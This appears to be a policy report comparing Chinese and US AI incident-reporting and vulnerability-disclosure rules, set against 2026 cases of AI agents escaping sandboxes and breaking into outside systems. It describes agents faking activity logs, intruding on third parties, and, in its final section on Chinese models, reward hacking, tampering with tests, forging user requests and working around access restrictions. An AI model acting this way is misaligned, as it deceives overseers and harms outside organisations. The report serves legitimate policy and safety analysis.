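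*China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the measures as narrower than the recent regulations on network data because the measures apply to events that cause harm. The network data regulations, in force since January 2025, also require companies to report security defects and vulnerabilities in the products and services they provide, within 24 hours if national security or the public interest is at risk. This requirement is much less useful for an experimental agent that no customer has used than for a public chatbot with a dangerous flaw.

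CAC could still treat an escape as reportable. Each of the three higher grades ends with a general clause covering other serious threats, and an agent that copied itself to outside computers might well qualify before it had done any measurable damage. But the company has to make the first judgement within four hours, without a numerical threshold to guide it.

A cautious company would probably report anyway. The first report is short, prompt reporting is a condition of leniency, and hiding something that later turns out to be serious is the worst option. So CAC may know of more escapes than the thresholds require companies to report, but the public would not hear of them through this system.

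### Emergency plans for AI

In February 2025 the Chinese leadership published a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI safety among the dangers the country should prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan covers what governments at every level do during disasters. It gives officials a reason to watch for AI emergencies, but it creates no special reporting duty for AI developers and sets no threshold for when an AI failure becomes an emergency.

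In September 2025, TC260 published an emergency response guide for generative AI services. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the guide provides methods for grading and classifying incidents, along with technical and management measures for responding to them. The classification takes account of causes, threats, methods of attack and harms. This helps staff decide in the first hour of an incident who needs to know and whether to take a service offline. The guide is written for generative AI services, so a laboratory testing an unreleased agent would have to adapt it.

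GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard behind the incident measures' four grades, classifies incidents by more than the harm they cause. Its ten types include cyberattacks, data incidents and equipment failures, as well as "hidden dangers", such as an unrepaired vulnerability, and "abnormal behaviour", such as unusual access to a system. An AI agent found operating outside its sandbox would fit "abnormal behaviour" quite well. But whether a company must report an incident depends on the incident's grade, not its type, and the grade depends mainly on damage.

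The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law does not fill this gap. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, also interprets it as only a statement of principle (*「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策*, 2026).

### The rules on software vulnerabilities

The state may learn more about misbehaving AI agents from the flaws they exploit than from the incidents they cause. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. MIIT, CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued China's rules on vulnerabilities in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. They apply even when a vulnerability has caused no damage.

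A company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to an MIIT platform within two days. The report names the product and version and describes the vulnerability's technical features, danger and reach. The platform passes the information to CNCERT and to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security. If the vulnerability is in a component that another company or project supplied, the provider must also notify that supplier immediately.

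The rules encourage but do not require people who find flaws in other people's products to report them to the state. These people may not publish a flaw before the provider has released a repair, unless they have consulted the provider and the two ministries have assessed the case. They also may not publish tools made for exploiting flaws. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish anything about vulnerabilities.

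They also may not tell any foreign organisation or individual, except the product's provider, about undisclosed flaws. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Windows may tell Microsoft, but may not tell an American government agency or a German hospital that runs Windows until the flaw is public.

If a Chinese developer's agents escaped and used a software flaw, the developer could report the flaw to the software's maker, as OpenAI did with JFrog. A Chinese maker would then have two days to tell MIIT. If the agents had used the flaw to break into a foreign host, the developer could warn the host of the break-in but could not easily explain how the agents got in, because only the developer, the software's maker and the Chinese authorities would be allowed to know about the flaw while it remained unrepaired.

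### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known test of the rules came less than three months after they took effect. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other software does. A huge number of systems around the world used Log4j, and an attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to record a short piece of text.

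The engineer had followed international custom by reporting the flaw to Apache, which maintains Log4j and could repair it. Apache released a repaired version about two weeks later, as news of the flaw spread and attackers rushed to use it. MIIT heard of the flaw from other security organisations on 9 December, 15 days after Alibaba Cloud had told Apache.

MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information. The company was not fined. It said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time.

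The legal basis for the penalty is debatable. Apache was the provider of Log4j, so Alibaba Cloud could claim that it was only a finder, and the rules only encourage finders to report. But a cloud company that builds Log4j into its own products is also a provider of those products, so the two-day limit would apply. Either way, other Chinese companies could see that Alibaba Cloud had lost standing with a regulator for telling the foreign maintainer first and the ministry late.

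### Z.ai's list of flaws

AI has made these rules much more important, because a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them. On 14 August 2026 the Beijing developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) launched GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but was clearly weaker at exploiting them. On ExploitGym, the task set OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

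Z.ai also tested the model on real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the company worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and a laboratory of the technology company Tencent. Z.ai said they had confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS, which American companies make, so the limits on sharing abroad were directly relevant.

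The accounts differ on how severe the flaws were. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described more than 1,000 as critical or high in severity. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported 1,097 flaws of medium to high severity, as did ChinaTechNews. All of these figures come from Z.ai.

With the launch, Z.ai opened a public website, the Security Disclosure Ledger, which tracked the flaws and whether they were public yet. At that point 53 were public, and Z.ai was keeping the others secret while it notified the affected projects. Security researchers elsewhere do much the same, and this arrangement did not obviously break the 2021 rules, provided that the published flaws already had fixes.

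Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website. Colville, who reported the removal, says Z.ai had said the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public, and that the website now promises to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. It is unclear whether a regulator ordered the removal. Nobody has published such an order, and Z.ai has not publicly given a reason that would settle the question.

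Colville infers that such channels are "at the mercy of the government" even when laboratories want to disclose. This is plausible, because the 2021 rules give three regulators power over the publication of flaws, and every Chinese security company knows what happened to Alibaba Cloud. But Z.ai might have acted before anyone asked. Its lawyers may have worried that the ledger counted as a platform for collecting vulnerabilities, which must be registered with MIIT, or its security partners may have pointed out that attackers could use a list of projects with secret flaws to find targets. Whoever made the decision, the change is evidence that Chinese companies find the state's channel safer than their own.

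### Is it better to keep flaws secret?

There is a good case for strict rules. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the fix, as they did within hours of the news about Log4j. A model that finds thousands of flaws makes this worse, because many free programs depend on a few volunteers who can't fix hundreds of problems at once. A two-day reporting deadline also stops a company from hiding an embarrassing flaw in its own product and lets the government warn power companies and hospitals early.

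The main objection is that the state's hackers may get the same information as its defenders. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* said that the increased use of previously unknown flaws by hackers based in China probably reflected the first full year of the new rules. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not prove that any particular flaw went from MIIT's platform to a hacker. Hackers could have found the flaws themselves, and Microsoft's data include only the attacks it detects.

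The state databases also have a poor record on openness. In 2018 the American security company Recorded Future reported that one of them, CNNVD, had changed the original publication dates of more than 200 entries. The company had earlier accused CNNVD of publishing dangerous flaws late, and the new dates hid the delays. Recorded Future identified CNNVD's operator as part of the Ministry of State Security, which could exploit flaws that nobody else knows about.

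The danger of early exposure is a strong reason to wait for a repair before publishing a flaw. It is a weaker reason to tell the state before the repair, because each additional recipient could leak the flaw. It hardly applies to the flaws that Z.ai said it had listed, because those were already public. Removing the ledger mainly made it harder for outsiders to check what GLM-5.3 had found.

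## What must an American company report, and how do the two systems compare?

An American AI developer has to report an incident to a government only if someone dies or is injured, the damage is enormous, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. This duty comes from state law, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only California's law was in force, and state officials decided that the break-in did not meet its threshold.

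### What counts as an incident in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the oldest of the three laws. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. Because coverage starts with training, a model that nobody outside the company has used can still cause a reportable incident, an advantage SB 53 shares with China's incident measures.

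A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

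California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. In China, a cybersecurity incident counts as "significant" once it causes a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000), so California's financial threshold is about 1,400 times higher.

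Only the deception category can cover a near miss. Late changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The radio station KQED had reached the same conclusion in July. Its article *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

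The second part of that explanation is doubtful. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. Mission Local reported that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. Such deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not define how much of an increase is material. A stricter regulator could have argued that the agents' conduct met this standard, since OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot about loss of control.

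A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a sensible reason to leave out ordinary hacking, where the AI company is just another victim, but a weaker reason to leave out an attack that the company's own models carried out.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. It wants the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security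 and expose its confidential information. Better monitoring would help, because OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents' attack, but it would not ensure that developers report what they find.

### Fifteen days, in confidence

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

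The report can be very short. It gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may amend it later but does not have to. On paper, China's authorities get a faster warning and a better explanation. A Chinese company has only four hours to make its first report, and must follow it with a full account of causes and repairs within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

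The public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that the shared copies may omit details that companies consider trade secrets. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names. Very few companies train models this large, so the office may have to leave out most of the interesting details to keep the companies anonymous.

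The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that reports could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. The argument for confidential reporting in China is much the same.

SB 53 requires companies to disclose more to the public before an incident than after one. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and responds to critical incidents. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, usually in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. China's regulator publishes the names of registered chatbots but not their test results, so the public learns more about a new model in California than in China. For models used only internally, the developer instead sends summaries of its risk assessments to Cal OES in confidence,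 normally every three months.

A large developer that fails to report an incident, publishes misleading statements about its safety practices or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under this part of the law.

The rule about frameworks could matter more than the reporting duty, because a break-in too small to report might still show that a company ignored safeguards it had publicly promised. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI case.

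### Who may speak up

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give any employee who uses it monthly updates on their response.

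Under SB 53, a covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who investigates misbehaving agents probably qualifies, but a salesperson who hears about them does not. Other employees can rely on an older Californian law that protects people who report legal violations, though it is less useful if the incident was dangerous but legal. Late amendments to SB 53 removed its protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises those changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

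The protection also doesn't extend to telling a journalist, though an American safety engineer can legally report to the government. It is still better than the Chinese incident measures, which offer no protection from retaliation.

It is hard to say how well the law works in practice. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that SB 53 is a critical first step, but that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The information is inadequate if the responsible office has to learn about a break-in from the news.

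### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the duty to report applies to all frontier developers, not only the large ones.

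The law is otherwise close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same definition of catastrophic risk, and an incident report in New York contains the same four pieces of information. New York's 72-hour deadline makes little difference if hardly any incidents have to be reported.

New York's regulator may have more room to clarify doubtful cases without a new law, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. Before the law was final, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The state attorney general enforces the act,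 and IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, adds that private individuals cannot sue under it.

Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in the summer of 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The report goes to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or a public safety authority within 24 hours. The penalties are the same as New York's.

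Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Law firms differ on how much of the audit the public will see. Skadden expects a redacted copy with a summary, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary". A summary alone could easily leave out a near miss that the auditor found in the company's logs.

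Illinois plans a report that aggregates information about individual incidents, much like California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that this report must not reveal trade secrets or endanger a developer's cybersecurity.

California also moved towards audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). An auditor with access to internal records could discover incidents that a company has missed or hidden. Neither China's incident measures nor SB 53 provides for such a check.

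### The federal government asks

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord could lead to future regulation but mostly concerns voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The auditors might well find incidents, but it is not illegal for a company to ignore the accord.

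Federal investigators can demand information after an incident. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Earlier that month, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Such inquiries usually begin once somebody suspects a problem, so they are a poor way to find incidents that nobody outside the company has heard of. Mission Local also reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

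The elections of 3 November may change this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes the request and predicts hearings and demands for documents in early 2027. From January the Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, which can force a company to hand over records it already has, but a standing duty to report requires a new law.

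Several proposals would create one. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, has called for mandatory incident reporting, enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. In the House, Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

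These bills will be hard to pass. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which in the Senate means 11 Republicans if everyone votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings in areas that interest both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Public opinion may help. National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. So far, the November elections have produced requests and drafts, and there is still no general federal rule requiring developers to disclose AI incidents.

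### How open were American companies in 2026?

American developers disclosed serious and embarrassing incidents in 2026, but they withheld others until someone else found out. They mostly decided for themselves when to disclose.

The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the software-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI seems to have disclosed this voluntarily, but Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, although SB 53 did not require a report.

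Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so three to four months may have passed between the first break-in and the announcement. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 did not cover either company's incidents.

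Anthropic and Meta both chose to publish, but OpenAI's admission on 21 July had made that choice easier. Anthropic disclosed nine days later, and Meta six days after that. A company attracts less attention when others have already owned up, and it risks looking worse than them if it stays silent and the story comes out. Alternatively, OpenAI's news may simply have prompted the other two to search their logs. The dates fit both explanations, and either way one company's disclosure probably led to others.

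Google confirmed an incident only after a press report. The press also revealed a second OpenAI case, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local credits Reuters with making the connection months later. KQED had warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had had no incidents. Incidents at Google and Meta have since come to light, and the caution still applies to the Chinese companies.

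OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A stricter reading of SB 53 would not have helped the Australians, because the law sets no deadline for warning victims in California or abroad.

The public knows far more about incidents at American AI companies than at Chinese ones, but American AI law does not seem to have brought any of the American cases to light. They became public through victims, reporters and the companies' own decisions. If American developers decided that disclosure was against their interests, current law would do little to stop them from withholding information about incidents.

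### The same break-in under both systems

Suppose a large developer is testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents leave their sandbox, enter another company's platform and copy some of its internal code. Nobody is hurt, and the agents take no personal data. The victim removes them the next day and puts its direct losses at 2 million yuan, or about $286,000.

| | China | California | New York, from 2027 |
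|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm to a network, graded mainly by the amount of damage | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | A critical safety incident, with catastrophic risk defined as in California |
| Deadline | 4 hours for most companies | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Recipient | CAC's provincial office, and the police if the company suspects a crime | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
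| Public notice | No general duty | No duty to announce the incident; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Safety frameworks and model reports, as in California |
| Maximum penalty | 2 million yuan for an ordinary operator under the Cybersecurity Law; more if personal data is involved | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Duty in this example | Unclear for both companies | None for the developer, unless the agents deceived it | Probably the same as in California |

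In California, the incident would not fall under three of the four categories. The agents did not steal a model's weights, the damage is nowhere near $1 billion, and the loss of control injured nobody. The fourth category, deception, might apply if the agents had hidden their activity from the developer. Otherwise the developer would not have to report the incident to Cal OES. The developer would probably reach the same conclusion in New York, but sooner.

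The loss is below China's 5 million yuan threshold, so unless the code counts as "important data", the incident is only a general one, which the victim may not have to report. The developer may have no duty to report either, because the damaged network was not its own and none of its staff intended a break-in. American criminal law could raise a similar problem over intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face deliberately, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

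In both countries, then, the developer could quite possibly tell no one. Neither SB 53 nor China's incident measures would require it to warn the victim.

If the agents in the example had copied the personal information of two million people, the victim in China would have to report the theft as a significant incident within four hours and would normally have to notify the people affected. SB 53 would still not apply, but KQED notes that California separately requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. In either country, the public could hear about the theft without learning that an AI agent was responsible.

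If the agents had instead cut off electricity to 150,000 people, the Chinese power company would have one hour to report it. The American developer would have no duty to report under SB 53 as long as nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. But if one patient died because of the outage, the developer would have to report it to California. A Chinese developer whose agents caused the same outage could still argue that reporting was the power company's job.

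China therefore covers a much wider range of damage, but it relies mainly on reports from the company whose network was hit. That company can describe the damage but may not know what caused it. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first. California requires the developer, which has the agents' logs and instructions, to report, but only in the very worst cases.

When it is unclear whether the law requires a report, a Chinese developer has reason to report anyway, because prompt reporting can earn leniency. SB 53 offers no comparable reward. On the other hand, an American developer or victim can usually publish its own account, including how the agents got in. China's rules on publishing intrusions and unrepaired flaws make this much harder. Chinese officials may therefore know about more small incidents than California officials do, even though the Chinese public hears about fewer than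 the American public does.

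## What is known about misbehaviour in Chinese models?

Chinese AI models cheat on their training tasks, look for answers outside their test environments and sometimes crash their developers' computers. Most of the evidence comes from technical papers that the developers published in 2026. Outsiders have also run a few tests. In one of them, in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, reached the internet from a sandbox. Nobody has published evidence that a Chinese developer's agent broke into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

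Colville surveyed the 2026 papers and found none that disclosed harm to a third party or an escape from a properly secured sandbox. The papers do describe reward hacking, the same behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

### Copying the answer

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Many of the programming tasks are old bugs from public software projects. The agent gets the project as it was before the fix, and tests check whether the agent has fixed the bug. But the original fix is usually still on the internet, so an agent can pass by finding and copying it.

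The clearest examples come from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi's report on its family of models with that name. One agent had to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that produces software manuals. It reasoned that "the issue is likely fixed in later versions" and looked for a newer release. Another downloaded the current version of the charting program Matplotlib to read the fix, and a third read the old discussion of a bug in the web software Django.

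A human programmer would do much the same, and no one's systems were harmed. It counts as cheating only because the exercise is meant to teach the model to fix bugs by itself. The worry is that training rewards the shortcut, so the model learns to look for a way around any task that is hard.

Xiaomi's published view of reward hacking changed within a year. In January, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described one form of it, in which a model looks up later changes in a project's history. Xiaomi's researchers had seen Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, learn to do this during training. They then cleaned up their own tasks and wrote that they had repeatedly confirmed that their model did not reward hack. The *MiMo-V2.6* report, dated October, says that newer models tended to reward hack in early experiments. The newer models may cheat more because they are more capable, or the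 researchers may have looked harder and for more kinds of cheating.

To prevent cheating, Xiaomi's team deleted leftover files that gave away solutions, blocked access to websites that carried them and told the agents not to look for existing fixes. It also added training examples in which the model corrects its own faulty reasoning. It then had a separate "hack agent" search the tasks for remaining leaks. The hack agent found many that the team had never seen, and the team repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent found no more. During the final training runs, a grading program gave zero to any attempt it confirmed as cheating.

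After all this, confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout training. That rate is low, but each training step involved about 25,000 attempts, so 2 per cent would be 500 confirmed cheats per step if the figure covers all of them. The figure includes only cheats that Xiaomi's graders caught. Punishing those might teach a model to cheat less visibly, although nothing in the report indicates that this happened.

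Some outside evidence shows how hard it is to remove every leak. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a different model, examined 2,698 of the MiMo coding tasks and found the finished solution still on the project's main branch in 519 of them, about a fifth. Xiaomi may have removed or blocked these copies in its own training runs, but anyone who reuses the tasks without the same precautions could train a model to copy solutions. *Avalon-M1* also found leaks outside Xiaomi's tasks. In SWE-rebench V2, another widely used collection, it traced 11 of 19 perfect scores to material the agent had fetched over the network.

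Alibaba's Qwen team doubts that anyone can eliminate reward hacking. Its June paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), lists several shortcuts that agents took in coding tasks. Some searched GitHub for the exact wording of a bug report. Others tampered with the tests or the software that ran them. One agent repeated the instruction not to change the tests, then wrote to the test folder anyway. As Colville reports, the paper concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when developers keep optimising a model towards an imperfect goal. Xiaomi's measures made cheating rare but did not end it, which is consistent with that view.

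The agent that repeated the rule and then broke it is more troubling than the one that looked up an old repair. Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, but they won't help much if the model interprets the instruction correctly and still prioritises the score.

In late September Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, published a comparison of Alibaba's latest model, Qwen3.8, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. According to Colville's summary, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most prone to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The admission about Qwen3.8 is more credible, since Alibaba had no commercial reason to invent it. The researchers did not measure whether any attempt succeeded.

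### Crashed machines at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, has published the most about damage to its own systems. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the company trains and tests its agents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a co-author, so the company's leadership presumably approved the disclosures.

Inside their sandboxes, agents searched the platform's files and internal messages for leftover answers. Some tried to forge requests from the user, and others tried to replace a basic system program to avoid checks. DeepSeek restricted access to files and internal channels in response, but one agent tried to get around the restrictions. Its attempt corrupted a file system and forced it to shut down. The agent was apparently looking for an answer, and the damage was a side effect.

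Agents also scanned for services they could reach outside the sandbox and used them to fetch existing code that did what the task required. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's final answer can't reliably show whether it solved the task as intended.

Colville describes these events a little more dramatically than the paper does. He writes that DeepSeek's model tried to forge official system instructions, and that it reached GitHub through other channels although it had been denied access. The paper says that agents tried to forge *user* requests and obtained code hosted on GitHub through services that copy public software, but its account of the misbehaviour does not mention a ban on GitHub. Whether access had been denied affects how serious the behaviour was, because an agent that works around a refusal is ignoring a boundary it might otherwise not have known about.

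Other failures were accidents. One agent ran an ordinary text search across an entire machine and set off a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a hacking exercise, another agent crashed its own kernel by running its attack inside its own container instead of on the target machine. A third started a command that never stops printing and filled tens of gigabytes of storage. People make such mistakes too, but an agent can make them at any hour and on many machines at once.

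Huang and colleagues describe agents as "untrustworthy" in a list of seven properties that the platform has to handle, alongside sudden surges in demand and interrupted jobs. The Korea Times quotes the word as a blunt warning, but in context it is closer to an engineering assumption. That makes it less alarming, but it also suggests that DeepSeek's engineers regard misbehaviour as routine.

The account of the misbehaviour leaves out how often it happened, when, and which models were responsible. The platform has served every DeepSeek model from V3.2 to V4.1, so the events could be recent or more than a year old. The most important omission is the rate. A single unit of the platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so a misbehaving agent in just one in 10,000 would mean 300 cases a day. Misbehaviour would be far rarer than that if DeepSeek has described nearly every case it ever saw.

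DeepSeek probably did not have to report any of these events to the authorities, because a crash inside its own cluster would rarely do enough damage to count as "significant" under China's incident measures. The technical paper therefore disclosed information that the official reporting system might never have collected.

### What the other developers say and leave out

The table combines Colville's survey with the papers described above. "None found" means neither the survey nor the papers contain such a disclosure, which is weaker than a company's statement that nothing happened.

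| Developer | Reward hacking | Reaching outside the test environment | Damage to own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Searched for leftover answers, tried to forge user requests | Fetched existing code through other services | Crashed kernels, a file system shutdown |
| Xiaomi | Copied published repairs | Downloaded them from public websites | None found |
| Z.ai | Looked for answers instead of solving tasks | Used network access that the sandbox allowed | None found |
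| Alibaba | Looked up repairs, tampered with tests | Searched GitHub; Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox | None found |
| Moonshot | Describes agents that explored "more aggressively" | None found | Crashes in early training |
| MiniMax | In mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots | None found | None found |

Colville points out that Moonshot does not mention any tendency of Kimi K3 to leave the sandbox in search of answers, which outsiders saw the model do in August. The omission is conspicuous because Moonshot's agents had so many opportunities to do so. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an independent newsletter's account of the model, Moonshot's 47-page technical report describes training in 51 million sandboxes. Moonshot does acknowledge that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems, and blames the growing capability of its agents.

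Colville considers MiniMax the least open of the six. In its posts about the M2 and M3 models, MiniMax discusses reward hacking frankly in some areas but doesn't say whether the models tried to escape their sandboxes. A reader can't tell whether MiniMax looked for such attempts and found none, didn't look, or found some and left them out.

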